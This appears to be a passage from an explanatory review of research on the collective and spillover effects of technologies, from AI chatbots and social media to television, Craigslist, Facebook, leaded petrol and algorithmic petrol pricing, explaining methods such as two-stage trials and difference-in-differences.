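These changes match the advice the chatbot gave. It attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Six widely used AI models showed the same tendency when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages. Chen and colleagues think developers' fear of lawsuits is part of the reason. A developer could be blamed for recommending a harmful drug, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. If they are right, part of the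 cost of the developer's caution is an externality. The extra caution about antibiotics could also do good, because Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe them.

The design could detect whether doctors who keep seeing patients with AI advice change how they treat everyone, including patients who have never used a chatbot. The trial found no measurable spillover of this kind. Patients without a link got similar treatment whether or not their doctor was also seeing patients who had one, and the two groups of doctors had similar records again as soon as the trial ended.

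But patients had used the chatbot before only about one in twelve online-booked visits to the first group of doctors, and including walk-in patients lowered that share further. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the level of exposure in the trial. A month at this level is weak evidence about a hospital where most patients arrive with AI advice. The comparison would also miss anything that affected all 179 doctors' patients equally. If extra tests lengthened the queue for scans, patients in both groups would wait longer, and the comparison would show no difference. If fewer antibiotic prescriptions slowed the spread of resistant bacteria, the benefit would go mostly to people who had never visited the hospital.

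As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a comparable trial of a general assistant such as ChatGPT, in which the share of users is randomised across towns, schools or workplaces.

### What people would pay for everyone to stop

Two-stage trials are expensive and need many separate places. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper method. They asked people to put a price on a change in everyone's use of TikTok or Instagram, to test whether these apps were collective traps. A collective trap is a product that people use because others do, even though they would prefer it not to exist.

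Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account on a platform for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They also asked how much the students would need if the researchers were asking all the other participating students at their university to deactivate too. A third question asked whether they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students deactivate, including themselves.

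The researchers designed the payments so that students would do best by answering honestly. A student states the lowest amount she would accept, the researchers draw an offer at random, and she gets the deal only if the offer is at least as high as her answer. Suppose four weeks of TikTok is worth $55 to her. If she asks for $80, she misses an offer of $65 that would have left her $10 better off. If she asks for $40, she may have to quit for $45, which is $10 less than TikTok is worth to her. Her answer can't change the size of the offer, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. For the collective option, the researchers told students that they would carry out the shutdown if they recruited two-thirds of the students at the university.

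The same four economists give the average valuations in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief:

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| A user quits while other participants are also asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants quit, as valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants quit, as valued by users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

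Economists usually value a free product by the first row, which makes TikTok look like a benefit of $55 per user. When the alternative is a campus without TikTok, the average user's valuation is −$24. In the equation, b is +55 and b + c is −24, so c is −79. Taken literally, a student who quit TikTok alone would be $79 worse off than if nobody on campus had it, and staying recovers $55 of that loss, so people can keep using a product they wish did not exist. The second row also suggests that b varies, since TikTok is worth less to a user when fewer other students use it.

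Valuations varied widely around these averages. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence, so a shutdown would make many of the other students worse off. Instagram's average of −$6 is small enough that a modest change in the sample could plausibly make it positive. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

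#### Did students believe the offer?

Students who think the collective shutdown will never happen have little reason to answer carefully, but such disbelief probably didn't create the result. In a 2023 working paper with the same title, Bursztyn and colleagues report that participants put the chance of the Instagram shutdown at about 45%, and that those who thought it more likely placed an even more negative value on the platform. They also argue that their estimate understates the harm, because some students would keep their accounts even if the shutdown went ahead.

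Students were predicting how they would feel in a situation few of them had experienced. They may have overestimated how left out they would feel if they quit alone, or how pleasant a campus without TikTok would be. They may also have been expressing a dislike of technology companies. To test for that, the researchers asked students the same questions about map apps, where missing out is hardly an issue. The collective valuation stayed large and positive, so neither the wording of the questions nor a general dislike of digital products is likely to explain the negative values for TikTok and Instagram.

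They also asked students directly whether they would prefer a world without each platform. Individuals' answers were highly correlated with the amounts they would pay, but the two measures rank the platforms differently. Among TikTok users, 33% said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% would pay to shut it down on campus. Among Instagram users, the figures were 57% and 46%. Both measures support the broad finding that many users feel trapped.

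Bursztyn and colleagues accept that college students are not typical users and expect the size of the effect to differ in other groups. A 50-year-old who uses Instagram to follow gardeners may not care what other people do. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together, and they disclose this commercial interest in the idea.

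### Parents who feel they have to keep up

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have asked users of AI assistants to price a collective shutdown in this way. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, people accepted $40 a week to quit alone, which corresponds to the first row of the table.

The closest study is about teenagers' schoolwork. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Parents gave an amount for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. As with the students, a random draw gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. Willingness to pay rose by about $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use, and was over 60% higher at 80% adoption than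 at 20%.

That rise doesn't show that AI makes anyone worse off, since a telephone is also worth more when other people have one. To judge the total effect, researchers need to know how parents value a world in which no student uses AI. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about this only in a yes-or-no question with no money at stake. Of parents who had read only about AI's benefits for writing and language tasks, 44% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use it. The share was 57% among parents who had also read about an experiment in which students' maths scores fell by nearly 20% after they lost access to AI.

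The information about the experiment made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but barely changed what they would pay for their own child to use it. This fits the idea that parents feel unable to leave a race. Parents who opposed AI for students but let their own teenager use it gave a reason that also fits, most often saying that non-users would fall behind. In a separate experiment, telling parents that 80% of teenagers used AI, instead of 40%, had no significant effect on how good they thought it was, so they were probably not just treating its popularity as a sign of quality.

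The sizes of these effects warrant caution. Only half of the parents who started the survey passed a check of whether they understood the payment rules, and the researchers excluded the rest. The parents also priced four hypothetical adoption levels side by side, which may have drawn their attention to what other families were doing. Since 56% of parents in the comparison group did not want AI removed from education, the study gives no clear reason to think the average parent would pay to remove it.

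### Measuring the whole collection

Some outcomes, such as the variety in a set of stories, exist only at the level of a group. Researchers can rate the quality of each story on its own, but to learn how AI affects variety, they also have to compare the stories with each other.

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas generated by a language model. According to the summary in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, especially those by the least creative writers, but also made the stories more similar to one another, because writers stayed close to the model's suggestions.

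Later studies have mostly found the same loss of variety, though its size varies widely. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI ideas were less diverse than people's in all five datasets it examined, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. In a reanalysis described by *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100% of people's. According to a synthesis cited in *One Tool, One Taste?*, the loss depends on the stage of the creative process at which people bring in AI.

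#### How variety falls as adoption rises

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out what happens between no adoption and full adoption. They define diversity as the average difference between two texts picked at random from the collection. Let x be the share of people who use AI. Both texts come from unaided writers with probability (1 − x)², both come from AI users with probability x², and there is one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Diversity is therefore

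D = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

where H is the average difference between two unaided texts, A is the difference between two texts written with AI, and M is the difference between one of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H = 0.60 and A = 0.30. The table gives the diversity of the collection for two values of M.

| Share who use AI | If M = 0.60 | If M = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.600 |
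| 10% | 0.597 | 0.615 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| 90% | 0.357 | 0.375 |
| All | 0.300 | 0.300 |

In the middle column, the first tenth of the population to adopt AI reduces diversity by 0.003 and the last tenth by 0.057, 19 times as much. In the right-hand column, diversity rises at first because AI texts are unlike anything the unaided writers produce, so a few of them add variety. A trial early in AI's spread could therefore find no loss of diversity, or even a gain, and a large loss could still follow once nearly everyone has adopted it.

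To estimate the real values, the researchers collected 50 answers to each of eight creative tasks for each of several ways of working. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a massive cloud was passing, or that aliens were draining the stars' energy. The paper gives three example answers from the AI, and all three involved something like dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

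Copying the AI's answer improved quality and saved effort the most, but it also reduced diversity the most. Diversity was higher when people edited an AI draft or the AI finished a person's draft, though still lower than when people worked alone. Mixing several AI models and letting people go back and forth over ideas also helped preserve diversity.

#### When AI help keeps variety

Using AI does not always reduce variety. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote creative metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI polishing their own ideas. AI ideas reduced variety in both groups, but AI polishing preserved it. Without AI, non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers, but this advantage was no longer detectable with AI ideas. AI ideas generally raised the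 ratings of individual metaphors, so most writers would have had a reason to use them even though they made the collection less varied. The exception was non-native speakers who worked in their own language, for whom individual ratings and collective variety both benefited.

Whether less variety is harmful depends on what the texts are for. Fifty people who ask for a pancake recipe may all be happy with the same one, but a toy company that gets the same idea from fifty designers has wasted most of what it paid them. The experiments measure how similar the texts are, often using another AI model, but don't measure what readers or companies lose from that similarity. They also usually give everyone the same task, which probably makes the texts overlap more than they would in ordinary use.

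Nguyen and colleagues' formula may understate the loss, though, because it treats H as fixed, as if other people's use of AI did not affect those who write without it. But writers read one another's work, and former AI users may keep the habits they picked up. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a seven-day experiment with a follow-up 30 days later, the boost to creativity disappeared once people no longer had ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike. If this holds outside the laboratory, H will fall as AI spreads, and later comparisons of AI users with unaided writers will show a smaller gap because the unaided writers have become more alike too.

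## Natural experiments from television, Facebook and other technologies

Earlier technologies reached some places years before others. Researchers can treat this staggered arrival as a natural experiment, comparing places that already had a technology with places that did not yet have it, as a substitute for randomly varying use across whole towns. When most people in a place start using a product at about the same time, the comparison measures the combined effect of their own use and their neighbours' use, which is close to b + c in the equation for individual and total effects. Effects that reach the whole country, including places without the product, still cancel out of the comparison.

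### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose one town gets a new technology and another doesn't, and researchers ask people in both towns, before and after the technology arrives, whether they sleep badly. The figures are invented.

| Share who sleep badly | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town that gets the technology | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Town that does not | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

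A researcher who compared the two towns only afterwards would blame the technology for a gap of 25 points, although most of that gap was already there. A researcher who looked only at the town with the technology would blame it for 10 points, although sleep also got worse in the other town. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other town's change from those 10 points, which gives an effect of 5 points.

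This comparison works only if both towns would have changed by the same amount without the technology. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually check whether the towns changed by similar amounts in earlier years. That check can't rule out a coincidence, such as a factory closing in one town the month the technology arrived.

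The social scientist Dean Eckles argues in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that the assumption is easier to believe when the two places start out alike. In the table, bad sleep rose by a quarter in both towns. If sleep problems tend to grow in proportion to how common they already are, the technology had no effect. If both towns had started at 20%, the researcher would get the same result whether they assumed that bad sleep would otherwise have risen by equal amounts or by equal proportions.

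### Television and voting

Turnout in American elections fell, most steeply between 1960 and the mid-1970s, even though early commentators had expected television to give Americans a clearer understanding of politics. In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) used the dates of the first stations to test whether television was part of the reason.

The US government licensed commercial television in July 1941 and then banned new stations during the war to save materials. Between September 1948 and April 1952 it issued no new licences, because stations had been interfering with one another's signals. Partly because of these interruptions, television took more than ten years to reach all markets. Once a market had a station, the share of households with a set often rose from zero to 70% in about five years.

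The first cities to get television were also the largest and richest, so simply comparing them with later ones would mix the effects of television with those of city life. But signals travelled roughly 100 miles, so Newton County, Indiana, with 27 people per square mile, got television when Chicago did. Gentzkow could compare such counties with equally rural ones that got television later because they were far from a big city.

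With full controls, each year of television lowered turnout in midterm elections by about 0.2 percentage points, or 2 points a decade. The estimated effect in presidential years was about a third as large, and the true effect could be zero. In his preferred calculation, which excludes the South, Gentzkow estimates that by 1970 television had lowered midterm turnout by 5.6 points, half of the decline since the 1950s, and presidential turnout by 3.1 points, about a quarter of the decline. Two other versions of the model give estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points for midterms and from 1.3 to 6.2 for presidential years, and Gentzkow advises great caution about the size of the effect.

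Television seems to have lowered turnout by drawing people away from sources with more political news. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes, and network radio carried about seven times as much scheduled news in 1950 and 1955 as network television did. Newspaper and radio use dropped sharply as television arrived. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. The effect on midterm turnout was also larger where one television market covered many congressional districts, so that stations could report little about each race. Broadcasters could not have seen any of this in their viewing figures, which showed that households with a set were already watching more than four and a half hours a day by 1950.

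The main objection is that the timing of television's arrival was not random. Without the full controls, the estimated reduction in turnout across all elections was 0.42 points a year. It fell to 0.14 once Gentzkow allowed for differences between counties in population, income, earlier turnout and other characteristics. About two-thirds of the raw relationship therefore reflected something other than television, and differences he could not measure may account for some of the rest. However, the estimate was negative in all 18 groups of similar counties he examined. It was largest in the most sparsely populated ones, which would be odd if the real cause were a change in big cities. Turnout in early-television counties also largely stopped declining relative to the others once the others had television too.

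Norway's experience suggests that television's effect on political participation depends on what it broadcasts. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) reports that public television increased participation as it spread across the country in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that turnout in municipal elections fell when commercial cable television arrived in the 1980s.

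### A predicted harm that did not appear

Many people also expected television to damage children's learning, and it became a popular explanation for falling scores on American college entrance tests in the 1970s. A study of 622 children in Boston in 1950 and 1951 gave reason to worry. Children with television did less homework, played actively for less time and had bedtimes nearly 30 minutes later than similar children without it.

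In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) looked for harm from television in the scores of more than 300,000 pupils tested in 1965. They compared older and younger pupils in the same area. If television reached an area in 1954, its sixth-graders had grown up with it, while its twelfth-graders had turned six before it arrived. Comparing the score gap between these grades with the same gap in other areas removes fixed differences between areas and differences between age groups.

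Each additional year of television before school age raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations (SD). The data rule out a harm larger than about 0.03 SD a year. That is a tight limit for one year, but small effects could add up over early childhood. If they do, five years of television might have raised scores by 0.10 SD, but a loss of up to 0.15 SD would still be possible.

Television's effects on verbal, reading and general-knowledge scores were most positive for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white. For children of highly educated parents, the effects were smaller and may have been negative. Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute this difference to the activities that television replaced. A child who would otherwise have heard little English could learn words from it, but for a child whose parents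 read aloud every evening, it could take time from something more useful.

Gentzkow and Shapiro stress that they studied only the long-run effects of preschool viewing, and only the television of the 1950s. Because they compared older and younger pupils, they would also have missed any effect television had on how schools taught everyone in an area. Still, television's staggered arrival allowed a fair test of a widely expected harm, and they did not find it, although television probably did lower voter turnout in the same years.

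### Free classified ads and local news

Craigslist, a website for free classified ads, shows how a product can affect people who never use it. American newspapers got 40% of their advertising revenue from classified ads in 2000, and Craigslist took away money that had been paying for reporters.

Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, followed more than 1,500 newspapers as Craigslist opened local sites across the United States between 1995 and 2009. Larger places with better internet connections got a site sooner. Once the researchers accounted for population and internet quality, the timing was unrelated to the size or staffing of the local papers. This makes sense because Craigslist was not in the news business and made little effort to maximise profits.

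After a site opened, local papers cut about 6% of the jobs they listed in an industry yearbook. The cut was 14% at papers that had employed a manager for classified ads, and so probably depended on them more. There was no detectable effect on the number of papers. Papers were more likely to cut editors who covered politics than those who covered sport or entertainment. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, had already found an earlier step in this process, in which papers that relied on classified ads suffered a larger drop in ad rates and lost circulation.

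Political coverage fell, but estimates of how much differ. In the 2021 draft, articles mentioning local members of Congress fell by about 30% at newspapers with a classified-ads manager compared with those without one, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU. A later account of the research, Butts (2025), *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, gives an average fall of 12% in mentions of politicians running in local congressional races. Fewer people read the newspapers afterwards, and the researchers found no sign that readers got more news elsewhere.

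Turnout did not change, but voters became less likely to support different parties for different offices in the same election, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. Djourelova and coauthors suggest that people who know little about a local candidate judge by party instead, and that primary voters find it harder to tell a moderate from an extremist. The findings on partisan voting and extreme candidates also appear in the published version, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025).

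Someone who sold a sofa through Craigslist saved the price of a newspaper ad. Part of the harm fell on a neighbour who had never visited the site and who voted knowing less about the candidates. A survey of Craigslist's users would not have revealed this externality.

The political effects are less certain than the job cuts because they come at the end of a long causal chain. Fast internet could have changed newspapers and politics at the same time, and the researchers had to measure its quality by the number of internet providers in each area, filling in some missing data. Comparing papers with and without a classified-ads manager helps, because faster internet should have reached the readers of both. Papers with such a manager were larger, but controlling for size did not change the result for jobs.

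### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted one group of colleges after another, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. For *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compiled the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges. The organisation that runs a large survey of students' health then matched these dates to its records of more than 430,000 responses from spring 2000 to spring 2008.

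The survey did not ask about Facebook, so students had no reason to adjust their answers to suit a theory about it, as people in a deactivation trial might. For the same reason, the researchers could not separate users from non-users, so the study estimates the effect on a whole student body, including those who never joined. About 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005.

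#### What changed

After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The index combines symptoms, such as feeling hopeless, with diagnosis and treatment of depression. The rise was about 22% as large as the effect of job loss estimated in an earlier review of studies. Depression and anxiety seemed to get worse, while the estimated effects on anorexia and bulimia were close to zero.

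To express this effect as a rate of depression, the researchers gave more than 500 other students both the survey's questions and a standard depression questionnaire. They used the answers to predict how the original respondents would have scored on that questionnaire. They estimated that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with depression by 2 percentage points, from a base of 25%, or about 200 more people at a college with 10,000 students. The figure fits Rose's argument about small shifts, since if a quarter of people are already above the threshold for depression, moving the whole bell curve by 0.085 SD would put nearly another 3% of people above it.

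The average increase in treatment was too small to be statistically significant. But students whose age, sex and similar traits put them at most risk of mental illness became more likely to get a diagnosis, therapy or antidepressants. The share of students who said depression or anxiety had hurt their academic work also rose by 3 percentage points, from a base of 13%. The survey's data on grades were too coarse to show whether grades fell.

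Braghieri and coauthors think that Facebook made students compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. The effect was larger among students with more reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus, belonged to no fraternity or sorority, or had credit card debt. Students' beliefs about how much their peers drank also changed, but their beliefs about peers' use of other drugs did not, which fits what people posted at the time. If this explanation is right, part of the harm is a spillover, because one student's party photo makes another feel lonely.

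#### How far the comparison can be trusted

Colleges that got Facebook early and those that got it late showed no clear sign of diverging in the years before it arrived. The researchers also checked for a known weakness of staggered designs. An ordinary analysis sometimes compares a college that has just got Facebook with one that already had it. If the harm is still growing at the college that got Facebook first, the effect at the other looks too small. Methods that leave out such comparisons showed harm that grew over the first few semesters, but they could follow it for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived.

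Eckles, who previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, takes the study seriously but doubts that the colleges are similar enough to compare. Facebook started with Harvard and other elite universities and reached many community colleges last. To protect colleges' privacy, the researchers received only the semester of each launch, so they had just four groups to compare. Students in the earliest group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to it. As in the example of the two towns, the result then depends a good deal on whether the groups would have changed by equal amounts without Facebook.

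Without the earliest group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD (standard error 0.040), with a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.14, which includes zero. The result also loses statistical significance without the last group. Eckles concludes that the result depends on comparing students at places like Harvard and Duke with students at community colleges.

The researchers replied that leaving out the earliest group could make the average effect look too small, because this group had Facebook for longest and because students at higher risk of mental illness seem to suffer more. Eckles accepts that this could affect the size of the average. But he argues that if the earliest group was at higher risk to begin with, there is more reason to doubt that, without Facebook, its mental health would have followed the same path as everyone else's.

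Both arguments have merit, and the smaller estimate doesn't settle the matter. It is less precise because it uses less data, and it is compatible with both no effect and the original 0.085. Another analysis compares students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook there for different lengths of time, such as a first-year with one semester of exposure and a final-year student with more than three. Longer exposure was again associated with worse mental health. That makes a real harm more likely than not, though its size is uncertain.

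#### From one launch to a national trend

Between 2000 and 2019, the share of students nationally who reported severe depression at least once in the past year grew by about 12 percentage points. Braghieri and coauthors also calculated that Facebook's arrival could explain about 3 of those points, or 24% of the increase.

This calculation assumes that students used Facebook about as much in 2019 as in 2005, that its effect stayed the same, and that the effect did not build up over time. The study found that harm grew with exposure, which casts doubt on the last assumption. Nearly all American colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, so under these assumptions the full 3-point effect would have appeared within a year or two, and something else would have to explain the increase after that. Facebook in 2004 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts, so an estimate from that time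 is weak evidence about the platforms of 2019. The 24% is better treated as a sign that an effect of this size would matter nationally than as a measured share of the trend.

### Quitting alone and a campus-wide launch

Other economists have studied Facebook by paying people to leave it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and had agreed to give it up for $102. Those who left were slightly happier, held less polarised views on policy and knew less about the news. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues ran a much larger trial with about 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. People who left for six weeks reported a better emotional state than those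 who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

These trials benefit from random assignment but, like the AI deactivation trial, they leave the people around each participant online. A student who quits Facebook alone misses the parties her friends announce there, whereas on a campus without Facebook they would have phoned her or put up a poster. Quitting alone may therefore help her less than being on a campus without Facebook would, and could even make her worse off, as with TikTok.

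Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival increased severe depression by 0.07 SD, close to the 0.09 SD effect in the 2018 trial on whether people had felt depressed in the past month. If 85% of students join and each becomes 0.09 SD more depressed, the campus average rises by 0.077 SD without any spillover. Taken at face value, the two results imply that spillovers were small, and Braghieri and colleagues tentatively suggest that direct use was the main cause.

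But the estimates are not precise enough to rule out spillovers. The error on a campus-wide estimate is several hundredths of a standard deviation, so a spillover half as large as the direct effect could go unnoticed. The trials and the launch also involved different people, and Facebook had changed a great deal by 2018. Four weeks without Facebook does not undo ten years of habits, so the effects of leaving it may not be the reverse of the effects of its arrival.

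### Leaded petrol

Researchers eventually traced a small harm per person from leaded petrol across a whole nation. From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to make engines run smoothly. Drivers benefited, while everyone who breathed the exhaust took in a little lead, including children whose parents had no car. Lead harms developing brains, but no parent can tell that a child with an IQ of 98 would otherwise have scored 101.

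Measurement became easier once exposure changed. From the mid-1970s new American cars had catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins, and regulators also limited the lead in petrol for older cars. Annest and colleagues (1983) used blood samples from a national health survey to show that average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, as the amount of lead in petrol fell.

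McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) later estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by 2.6 points (0.17 SD), a total loss of 824 million points. If everyone lost the same amount, the share of people with an IQ below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 3.4%, an increase of nearly half.

The evidence for the fall in blood lead is more direct than the evidence for the lost IQ points. Researchers measured blood lead in a national sample, but they had no identical country without leaded petrol to compare with the United States. They calculated the IQ loss by combining estimates of blood lead with the effect per unit of lead found in smaller studies, which had to adjust for differences between families. Blood lead also comes from paint and water pipes, so petrol does not account for all of the loss.

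Even so, lead was easier to study than AI, though it took about half a century from the first sales of leaded petrol to measure its effect on lead levels in the nation's blood. A blood test can measure people's exposure even if they don't know about it, and lead does the same damage whatever the purpose of the drive. No test can measure how much of what someone read last week came from a chatbot, and a chatbot's effect depends on how it is used, such as whether it teaches a student algebra or does the homework for them.

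### Bans, outages and launches of AI

ChatGPT became available in much of the world on the same day in November 2022, so researchers had no equivalent of the staggered, years-long rollouts of television and Facebook. Countries that it did not reach make poor comparisons because they may have had other chatbots. China, for instance, soon had popular ones of its own.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using a sample of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use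 of tools for bypassing the block increased at the same time.

In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 GitHub users. In the short term after the ban, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The findings changed between the two versions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either. The later result is consistent with the banned tool having helped experts with routine work and slowed beginners down, but a few weeks of code on one website can't establish that.

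The ban is even less informative about a whole population. If one Italian in ten used ChatGPT, half of them found a way around the block, and losing access changed a user's well-being by 0.1 SD, the national average would move by 0.005 SD. A simple comparison would need more than 600,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably. Four weeks is also too short for lost skills to return or for employers to change whom they hire.

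Service outages remove a chatbot from everyone at once, including a user's friends and colleagues, which a deactivation trial cannot do. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially for companies with fresh news. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news. But an outage usually lasts for hours, and people can put off a task until the service returns. Researchers can therefore use outages to study what people were using the tool for that day, but not how several years of use had affected them.

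The best-known staggered launch of an AI tool took place inside one company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer gradually gave them an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. During outages, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, whereas Meng's model of cognitive debt would predict the opposite for people who stop thinking for themselves.

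That result covers customer service agents whose tool suggested answers but left the final reply to them. It may not apply to a student who has an AI tool write a whole essay. Because the researchers compared agents within one company, they could not measure the effects on people the company no longer needed to hire, or on rival companies without such a tool.

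## Records of shared resources and markets since AI spread

Some AI software, unlike ChatGPT, has spread one business at a time, and many adopters interact on websites or in markets that keep records of all participants. Researchers can use these records to study how adopters affect one another and people who never chose to use AI. Nobody assigned the software at random, so each result depends heavily on what the researchers compared.

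### Petrol prices in Germany

In 2017, software that sets prices without human help became widely available to German petrol stations. It learns from past sales, costs, the weather and rivals' prices, and keeps adjusting the price to raise profit. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used a public database of prices at every German station to study margins, the gap between what a station charges and what its fuel costs.

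Stations don't disclose whether they use the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They looked at how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

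Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a manager might buy the software just after a nearby rival has closed, which would raise margins anyway. The researchers therefore used differences between brands as an instrumental variable. If a chain's headquarters supports the software, its stations become more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

Clark and Ershov (2023) report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, with large differences between local markets.

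| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No clear rise |
| Two or three stations, some of which adopt | No clear rise |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

A software company that tried its product at one station per town would therefore find no effect on margins. Margins would rise only once every station in the town had bought it, at drivers' expense. The equation for individual and total effects is too simple for this case, because one station's adoption affects margins only if its rivals adopt too.

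A likely reason is that fast software makes price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents, earning €120 each. One cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 300 litres a day from the other. Its daily earnings rise to €130, so if the rival takes a week to respond, the cut brings in an extra €70. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, no customers move and both stations earn €100 a day. Neither then has a reason to cut prices, even though they haven't agreed to keep them high.

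The data fit this account. In markets where all stations adopted, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. Assad and colleagues also found, in their 2020 draft, that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, as expected if the software had to learn that price cuts are unprofitable. Stations without competitors saw no such gain, which suggests that the software didn't raise margins just by predicting demand better. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the firms behaved anticompetitively, and note that competition law in most countries doesn't forbid a firm from independently adopting such software.

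The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. The estimate was 12% overall and nearly 30% where there were two stations and both adopted the software in the 2020 draft, but 9% and 28% in another version listed under Assad's name. Headquarters that promoted the software may also have made other changes, such as how they advised stations to compete, and the brand comparison could not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the software.

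In the 2020 draft, the increase where both stations adopted was 3.4 cents a litre, or €1.70 on a 50-litre tank. If drivers buy about as much petrol as before, stations gain nearly all of what drivers lose.

### Cover letters that no longer set anyone apart

Tailoring a cover letter to a job takes time, and strong candidates may be more willing to spend it. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong, and 15 of them write a tailored letter, as do 16 of the other 80. An employer who picks at random from the applicants with tailored letters has a 48% chance of getting a strong candidate, compared with 20% when picking from all 100. Once AI writes a tailored letter for every applicant, the chance falls to 20%.

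Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for online jobs. They used a language model to rate how closely each application fitted the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before AI writing tools spread, but not afterwards.

To work out who lost, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and simulated hiring if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. This hurt the able workers and the clients who would have hired them.

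These percentages come from a simulation. The comparison before and after AI may also reflect changes in the jobs and the applicants as well as the letters, because AI can do some of the work that people advertise on such websites.

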